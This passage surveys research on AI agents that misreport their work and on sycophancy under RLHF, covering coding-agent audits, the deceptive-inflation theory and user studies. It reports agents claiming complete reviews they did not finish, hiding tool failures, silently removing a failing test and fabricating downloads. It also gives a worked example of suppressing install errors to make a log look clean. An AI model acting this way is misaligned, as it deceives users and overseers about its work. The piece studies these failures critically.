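Coding agents are useful for testing these ideas because logs record both what they did and what they reported. Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five long but feasible review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files for each task fitted within the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

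In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Reading the remaining files would have fixed the problem. In these incomplete runs, agents admitted the gap 19.6% of the time, left it unmentioned 27.5% of the time and falsely claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent didn't admit the gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The false claims mattered because agents missed 58.2% of the defects planted by the researchers in those runs, compared with 32.4% in runs where they read every file. The researchers designed the tasks to make incomplete reading likely, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

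In a further experiment, some agents had to delegate part of the reading to subagents, which probably meant less work for the main agent. Complete reviews became more common, but when a review was still incomplete, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the AI model. The fix, disclose or hide model would predict this pattern, because a lower c can turn hiding into fixing but has no effect on the choice between hiding and disclosing. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded convincing summaries, but did not test this explanation.

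False reports are also common in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 sessions, some of them from the same public dataset. The figures differ largely because Yang and colleagues counted even minor false or unsupported claims.

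Some of these claims may be honest mistakes, but mistakes alone would probably not favour the agent so consistently. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the logs, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the logs. In one of Zhang's cases, the agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but it left this out of its summary and said that it had converted the tests.

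An agent may leave something out because its report is short rather than to conceal it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, including failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record recovered 92.7% of the answers, while readers with only the agents' reports recovered 52.0%. When the reports were rewritten at the same length using the full record, readers recovered only about eight percentage points more, so much of the gap probably comes from brevity. When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, so a user who asks about failures can learn much that the report omits.

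There is some evidence that agents make fewer false claims when users can check the work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. False claims of success made up 44% to 52% of failures in settings where only the agent could act on the system, compared with 3% in a setting where the simulated user could check the system independently. This fits the role of q in the model, but the settings involved different tasks, and a user who can check may correct the agent before it makes a false claim.

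The evidence on c is mixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks, as cited by Smyth and colleagues. Advani found more false claims of success on easier tasks, where agents explored little before declaring that they had finished. Those agents may not have known that anything was wrong, and the model applies only to faults that the agent knows about.

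Users express more disapproval when they catch an agent in a false report. Yang and colleagues studied cases in which users challenged a false report and the agent then admitted it. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user, and 40.28% of users' messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. About half of the messages were still neutral in tone, so the penalty for being caught was often mild.

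An agent that weighed the chance of being caught would have little reason to make some false claims. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), a developer asks an agent to check a feature item by item. The agent reports that all ten tasks are complete, and the developer's next message describes an error caused by a missing database column. An agent calculating how to win approval would expect a user who asks for such a check to try the feature at once. The agent's claim looks more like a habit than a calculation, as the Meta chatbot's farewells did.

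## What happens when the user sees only part of the work?

Users often rate work that they have only partly seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an early RLHF experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from videos. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball it was meant to grasp, but evaluators who thought it had grasped the ball rated it well. Most of Lang and colleagues' paper is about this problem. Unlike the fully informed user described earlier, the user in their main model doesn't know the agent's policy.

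### How good the work looks

The agent's work takes its environment through a sequence of states, s. The return, G(s), is the total true reward of that sequence. The user sees only some observations, such as a log file, and values the work at its expected return given what they believe happened. Lang and colleagues call this value G_obs(s).

For example, intact files might again be worth 10 and damaged ones 0. A manager who sees a complete folder list and infers a 90% chance that the files are intact would value the job at 9. If the files are actually damaged, G is 0 and G_obs is 9.

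The true value J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over everything that can happen under π, and the apparent value J_obs(π) is the same average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues assume that the user compares two pieces of work at a time and usually prefers the one with the higher expected return, more reliably when the gap is large. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF favours the policy with the highest J_obs. This is because the method assumes that the user saw everything, so it treats the value that the user placed on the log as the value of the work itself.

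### Two ways to look better

If G_obs is higher than G, the user overestimates the work, and the overestimation error E⁺ is the difference. If G_obs is lower, the difference is the underestimation error E⁻. At least one of the two errors is zero for any single job, so averaging over all the jobs done under a policy gives

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

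- Deceptive inflation: the work looks better (J_obs is higher) and the user overestimates it more (E⁺ is higher).
- Overjustification: the work is worth less (J is lower) and the user underestimates it less (E⁻ is lower).

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Describing last week's work takes 15 minutes, which leaves 45 to plan the next steps. A student who spends the whole hour on last week's work leaves the adviser better informed, but gets no help planning the next steps.

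Their Theorem 4.5 compares π*, a policy that is truly best, with π_obs, a worse policy that looks best. If each state always produces the same observation, a π_obs learned through RLHF must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof starts from the fact that π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* but a lower J, which makes J_obs − J larger for π_obs. By the equation above, E⁺ − E⁻ is also larger, so E⁺ must be higher or E⁻ must be lower. A higher E⁺ together with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with a lower J is overjustification. The proof uses the assumption about observations only to show that RLHF maximises J_obs. The other steps are arithmetic and don't depend on whether the agent intends to deceive anyone.

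*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the user's error favours it by at least as much as its true value falls short of the best policy's. For example, a shortcut that is worth 3 units less to the user than the best work can win only if the user's error, meaning their estimate minus the true value, is at least 3 units higher for the shortcut than for the best work.

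### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that must install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. The drivers are worth 1 to the user. Installing CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails.

The agent can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to the installation command. The user dislikes hidden failures, so each one subtracts a further r. A successful installation shows up in the log whether or not error messages are discarded. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

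Let p_hide be the probability, in the user's mind, that such a silent log conceals a failure. If the agent stopped after the drivers, the work is worth 1, and if it hid a failure, the work is worth 1 − 5 − r. The user therefore values a silent log at

(1 − p_hide) × 1 + p_hide × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_hide(5 + r).

A failure that the log reports is worth −4. Hiding the failure looks better if 1 − p_hide(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means

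p_hide < 5/(5 + r).

If r is 1, the agent hides failures unless the user is more than 83% sure that a silent log means the installation failed. If r is 15, the user needs to be only 25% sure to stop the agent from hiding them. If r is 0, the agent hides failures unless the user is certain. The chance that the installation succeeds doesn't affect the threshold, because the two commands give different results only when it fails.

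The next table assumes that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that r is 1.

| What the agent does | True value (J) | How it looks if p_hide is 0.5 | How it looks if p_hide is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

The agent gains by hiding errors even when the user thinks that half of all silent logs conceal a failure. If it always hid them, every silent log would conceal a failure, and a user who noticed this would raise p_hide to 1. The agent would then no longer gain by hiding errors, for much the same reason that Grossman's seller discloses how many apples are in the box. But the user in this model never notices, because their belief stays fixed while the agent learns.

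More suspicion doesn't always help the user. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. Trying to install it is then worth −2.5 on average, while stopping after the drivers is worth 1, so the agent should stop. But if p_hide is 0.9, the user rates stopping at −4.4, because they suspect a hidden failure. On average, they rate trying and hiding errors at −2.9, and trying and showing errors at −2.5. The agent therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, and lets the user see the failure, to avoid seeming to have hidden one. This overjustification leaves the user 3.5 worse off on average than if the agent had stopped.

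This agent would not stop after installing the drivers, however suspicious the user was. If it tries to install CUDA and hides any errors, a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers, and a successful one leaves a better log. When the chance of success is above zero but below a third, the best policy is to stop after the drivers, so training on this user's ratings never finds it.

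### Long logs for a suspicious user

In Lang and colleagues' second example, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can now add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a log with no errors means either that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. The agent can also choose a verbose log, which proves that the installation succeeded but which the user would rather not read.

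Compared with having Python alone, NumPy is worth 5, a failed attempt is worth −1, and a success with a verbose log is worth 5 − r. Let p be the chance of success and p_default the probability, in the user's mind, that a silent log means NumPy is installed. With verbose logging the user sees what happened, so the work looks as good as it is:

p(5 − r) − (1 − p) = p(6 − r) − 1.

If the agent does nothing, the user values the silent log at 5 × p_default. Doing nothing therefore looks better than a verbose installation if p_default is above (p(6 − r) − 1)/5. If p is 0.5 and r is 1, this threshold is 0.3.

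| What the agent does | True value (J) | How it looks to a trusting user (p_default = 0.9) | How it looks to a suspicious user (p_default = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy with the default log | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs NumPy with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The suspicious user gets a long log and loses half a unit of value, which is overjustification, while the trusting user doesn't get NumPy. The quiet installation is the best choice, but it never earns the most approval, because doing nothing produces the same silent log without risking a visible error.

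With the trusting user, doing nothing counts as overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. The user would have slightly underestimated the quiet installation, by 0.25 on average, and doing nothing removes that underestimate while lowering the true value. The formal definition of overjustification therefore covers more than the name suggests, because the agent has made no effort to look better.

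Rating silent logs differently does not always solve the problem. Lang and colleagues give an example in which no way of rating works. In a version of it for the server move, the assistant can leave the files where they are, make a worthless copy that produces a complete folder list, or make a careful copy. The careful copy produces the same list but occasionally aborts, leaving the files where they were. If the manager prefers complete lists, the worthless copy is the most reliable way to produce one. If the manager prefers files left in place, the assistant leaves them. If the manager rates the two outcomes equally, the assistant has no reason to choose one option over another. The careful copy would be the assistant's first choice only if the manager looked inside the files.

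### What better modelling can recover

Developers might be able to correct for the user's limited view if they knew what the user believed on seeing each log. They could then work out which true returns would explain the user's choices. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* explores this idea. In the robot hand example, developers would treat the good rating as a rating for a grasped ball, because the evaluator believed the hand had grasped it.

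Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 describes how much this can recover. Let Γ be the operation that adds up the rewards of individual states to give returns, and let B be the operation that turns returns into the user's expected value for each log. Even with unlimited comparisons and full knowledge of B, the user's choices determine the returns only up to a constant and any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ.

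Here im Γ contains all the returns that some set of state rewards could produce, and ker B contains all the changes to returns that leave the expected value of every log the same. A change that belongs to both does not affect the user's choices. Lang and colleagues call the set of these changes the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the user's choices are enough to work out what the user wants.

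Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The user's choices therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases. If the user considers both equally likely, the true values of 10 and 10 would lead to the same choices as 110 for success with error messages off and −90 for success with them on. An agent trained on the second pair would always switch off error messages, and more comparisons of the same kind would not expose the mistake.

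The NumPy example has no such ambiguity. The user's judgements of other logs determine the value of stopping after installing Python. Their judgement of the silent log is an average of the values of stopping and of a quiet success, so it then determines the value of the quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested this correction on a simulated user in four settings, two for each example. Training that accounted for the user's limited view found the best policy in three of them, while standard training found it in none. The three were both NumPy settings and one CUDA setting, where the theory predicts some ambiguity and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the other CUDA setting, the agent hid errors with or without the correction. The simulated user followed the assumed model exactly, so the experiment gives little indication of how the correction would work with people.

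Developers would have to estimate real users' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. But they point out that people don't hold beliefs about every detail of a complicated system, and that beliefs differ from person to person. Li and colleagues argue that beliefs specified by hand don't carry over to tasks done in ordinary language, where an agent can report almost anything. They instead train a second model to look for deception in the full record of the agent's work.

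The theory also assumes that users calculate expected returns, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice. They seem right about people's ability to weigh evidence, but the theory's assumption of a fixed belief may be pessimistic, because real users can learn an agent's habits and start checking its silent logs. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the model also leaves out the harm done after the rating, when users act on a false impression. The model doesn't cover assistants that interfere directly with what users observe, either.

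### Evaluators short of time

A user may have access to everything that matters but lack the time to examine it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

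The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

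| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They were trying at least as hard after RLHF as before it, since they still used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs.

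The trained models' wrong answers had become more convincing. In the reading task, the models invented plausible-sounding evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In programming, their code was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. One of the trained model's programs passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it passed every test its evaluator wrote. The overall result resembles deceptive inflation, because approval rose along with the share of wrong answers that people accepted. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

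The reading results are weaker evidence than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

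Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward. They used a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave both it and the reward model enough of the text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would still have found the remaining wrong answers more convincing.

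In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long inputs is common in training. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Some users are like this, but that doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the passage. In Lang and colleagues' theory, the agent sees everything and the user sees only part. In the reading task, however, the agent was mostly guessing, so it learned to bluff about things it didn't know rather than conceal things it knew.

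The programming results withstand the criticism better. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

### Agents that know what the user can't see

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to the one in the theory. An assistant helped shoppers choose between products and could see a table of their features, while the shoppers could see only the prices. The researchers controlled the cheapest product's table entry for the feature the shopper wanted. They compared a small language model before and after RLHF aimed at the user's immediate satisfaction.

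| What the assistant's table said | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers tested the three conditions equally often, so the table supported about 73% of the assistant's positive claims before RLHF and only about 39% afterwards. The assistant's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that its claims had come to depend less on the facts, though it had not become much more confused about them. In the last row, the assistant told the shopper the opposite of the bad news it had been given, which is hard to explain by missing information.

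Later tests have found similar behaviour in already trained agents but have not isolated its cause. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. The user could see only the final report, and the researchers counted it as deceptive if it made a task look successful when the record showed failure. This is close to Lang and colleagues' overestimation error if success is scored as 1 and failure as 0.

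When the tool for reading a file was broken, agents didn't report the failure in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi-K2) of cases. In another task, the agent couldn't open the file it needed, but the same folder held a readable file with a similar name. In 90% of cases, GLM-4.5 used that file without saying so. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

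These rates come from 2025 models tested under conditions designed to make them fail, and the study doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour. *DecepEval* (2026), a newer benchmark, also tests whether agents conceal tool failures, and adds pressures such as an editor's warning that missing a deadline could get the agent replaced.

Guo and colleagues found that agents hid failures much more often when the user demanded a strict output format, such as a multiple-choice answer. An agent that may reply only with a letter has no room to report that a file wouldn't open.

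## What if users prefer to be agreed with?

A user who can see everything that matters may still prefer the worse answer. Suppose the manager in the server example writes, "I think those 40 files were already corrupted before the move." The logs open on the manager's screen show that the files were fine. The assistant can point this out or reply, "Yes, that's probably what happened." If managers tend to rate the second reply higher, an approval-maximiser chooses it, without hiding anything or trying to change the manager's mind. This is sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is false.

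In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show that whether RLHF makes a model more sycophantic depends on how the reward model scores the answers the model already gives.

### What optimisation amplifies

Before RLHF, a language model gives various answers to the same prompt, each with some probability. Call this starting distribution π_base, and let r(y) be the reward for answer y. RLHF usually looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from π_base. A number β sets how strongly it pursues reward. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

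π_β(y) = π_base(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z.

Here Z is the average of e^(βr) under the starting model. Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it corrects the mistake. Shapira and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the effect of training on the rate of agreement:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

The rate of agreement before training is the average of A, and the rate after training is the average of A × e^(βr) divided by Z, so the change is the covariance of A and e^(βr) divided by Z. Z is always positive, so training increases agreement exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens when agreeing answers have larger values of e^(βr) on average than correcting ones under the starting model. The same proof applies to the farewells that Meta's chatbot learned to add.

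When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is close to β × Cov(A, r). The covariance is positive exactly when agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two means the mean reward gap.

The next table shows how often the trained assistant agrees with the manager's mistake, assuming its two replies were equally likely before training.

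| Reward | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing reply scores 0.5 higher | 62% | 88% |
| Both replies score the same | 50% | 50% |
| Correcting reply scores 0.5 higher | 38% | 12% |

The last row matters as much as the first, because optimisation magnifies whichever preference is in the rewards. If raters favour correction, the same training makes the model less sycophantic, and stronger training reduces sycophancy further.

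The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the mistake. If it does so only 1% of the time, a reward gap of 0.5 raises this to 7% when β is 4. Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the facts is therefore almost immune, but agreement in this example reaches 60% when β is 10.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, through a method known as best-of-N: they draw N answers and return the one with the highest reward. The size of the reward gap may not matter here. If the agreeing reply always scores higher, even slightly, the assistant corrects the manager only when all N draws are corrections. With four draws from the evenly split model, it agrees 94% of the time.

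### From raters' choices to rewards

The gap comes from raters' comparisons of replies. Reward models commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the gap between two replies' rewards equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose the agreeing reply 62% of the time. This is a fairly mild preference, but at β = 4 it produces a model that agrees 88% of the time.

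Shapira and colleagues consider pairs of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. They prove that, if the formula fits people's choices, the mean reward gap between the two answers equals the average log-odds that people choose the one that agrees. If the formula fits only roughly, agreement still has the higher mean reward as long as the bias towards it in these pairs is large enough compared with the error in the fit.

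Counting how often raters choose agreement isn't enough to predict whether optimisation will increase it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, because the fawning replies lose so heavily. Very weak optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the fawning replies have almost disappeared, and agreement has risen from 50% to 57% of replies. Training can thus remove the crudest flattery from a model while making it more sycophantic overall.

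Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's view. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Because this bias is towards whatever the user thinks, it can favour either side of a dispute, depending on who is asking, and collecting prompts from people with opposing opinions wouldn't remove it.

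Raters might also share the user's mistake. A manager who believes that the files were already corrupted will think that the agreeing reply is the accurate one. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that RLHF produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers than when somebody else does. If they are right, training on thumbs-up ratings would tend to produce more sycophancy than training on paid annotators' ratings, because thumbs-up ratings nearly always come from the person who asked the question, while a paid annotator might not share that person's misconception.

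### Do reward models favour agreement?

To find out how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues added user pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on people's comparisons.

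On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's misconception had a higher mean reward than answers that corrected it. The proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes. The rewards favoured correction on most prompts, but a model that learns to endorse a third of its users' misconceptions would still be a poor adviser.

The researchers then split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher mean reward, and applied best-of-N to answers from another model. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where rewards favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. They also found that an existing model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it had started from.

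The same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the answers, which makes the best-of-N result less surprising. The result is mainly useful for showing that a gap measured on answers written to instruction carries over to answers that a different model gives without being told to agree or correct. The figure of 30% to 40% is less certain, because the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions and the reward models may partly have rewarded an encouraging tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the prompts are also odd. One of three that they picked at random is a request for the assistant's favourite colour, and it is unclear what correcting the user would mean there.

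### How people rate agreement

Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether users like flattery. The strongest evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which reports three experiments on personal conflicts with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

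Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more and said they were more likely to return to it. After the live chats, people who had used the endorsing chatbot rated themselves 25% higher on having been in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at up to 62% and 28%. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had read endorsing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

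In the imagined disputes, participants preferred the worse advice, at least by Reddit's standards. The live chats are harder to interpret, because nobody established who was in the right and the comparison chatbot disapproved of everyone. It's possible that participants preferred endorsement to disapproval but would have liked a balanced reply best. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that participants often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. Many participants also described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they probably didn't think they were rewarding flattery.

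In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and with no such instructions. The objective version was told to disagree respectfully when it had good reason to. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without these instructions and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one.

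Then 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. The objective version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the ordinary version averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly better than the ordinary one. In a separate study, 198 people asked for feedback on their emails, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they had used.

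These results suggest that accuracy can lower users' approval of an assistant, but they don't prove it. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions and approval in discussions of opinion, so no participant chose between a right answer and a pleasing one. They also didn't separate what the assistant said from how warmly it said it, so people may have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement.

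Other studies also suggest that a chatbot's manner matters. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) tested a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy. People who found a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, and those who found it enthusiastic tended to trust it more. Trust had almost no correlation with how uncritically they thought the chatbot agreed with them.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated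 Chatbots* (2026), by contrast, average trust scores were 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. One participant distrusted the opposing chatbot because it had switched to her opinion after a single question, so giving in can also reduce approval.

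The main evidence that users don't want chatbots to be more sycophantic comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). About 1,500 people made decisions in ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money or estimating a tax bill. Before deciding, they said which way they were leaning, and for some tasks they then talked to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, users found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again.

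People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together with the ordinary chatbot than without one, by 0.22 standard deviations, so it did not push them further towards their first inclination. Answers to questions with a correct solution also became slightly more accurate. Extra sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not reverse it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users learn something from the chatbot's arguments and allow for its usual bias, much as the manager in an earlier example subtracted the padding they expected. Such users are misled only when the chatbot is more sycophantic than they are used to. Frequent users of AI moved further from their first inclination than others did, which fits this explanation.

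These findings are compatible if people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery. Ratings would then rise as an assistant goes from critical to agreeable, and level off or fall as it becomes fawning. An agent that maximises approval would avoid fawning and agree in ways that users take for good judgement.

### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that many users found too agreeable. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

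OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift larger. The reward gap shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while the thumbs signal scores agreement 1 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the gap in favour of agreement is

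w − 0.5(1 − w) = 1.5w − 0.5.

In this invented example, training still reduces sycophancy slightly when thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have a weight of 0.3, but increases it when the weight is 0.4. OpenAI called its own explanation of the episode an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

OpenAI's tests before the launch missed the problem. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to launch based on their response. This trial relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between responses and how much people used the model. It therefore had much the same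 weakness as the new training signal, because a model that has learned to please users will tend to score well on measures of user approval.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users' ratings were good.

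### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction to the reward itself. For prompts in which the user's view is false, they subtract a penalty λ from any answer that agrees with it:

corrected reward = r − λA.

The penalty is just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones, then

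λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)).

In the example with two equally likely replies, the penalty λ is 0.5 at either strength of optimisation. It cancels the reward gap, so the assistant still agrees with the manager half the time. If the rewards already favour correction, λ is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the one this penalty produces is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so it should preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from people's other preferences. The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had, though developers could choose a larger one.

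The formula gives a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty for all prompts that contain false views. They did not train a model with either version, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

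OpenAI did something similar when it trained GPT-5, scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. But when Naveed and Fain tested the later GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions, it still agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions where a neutral model would average 50%.

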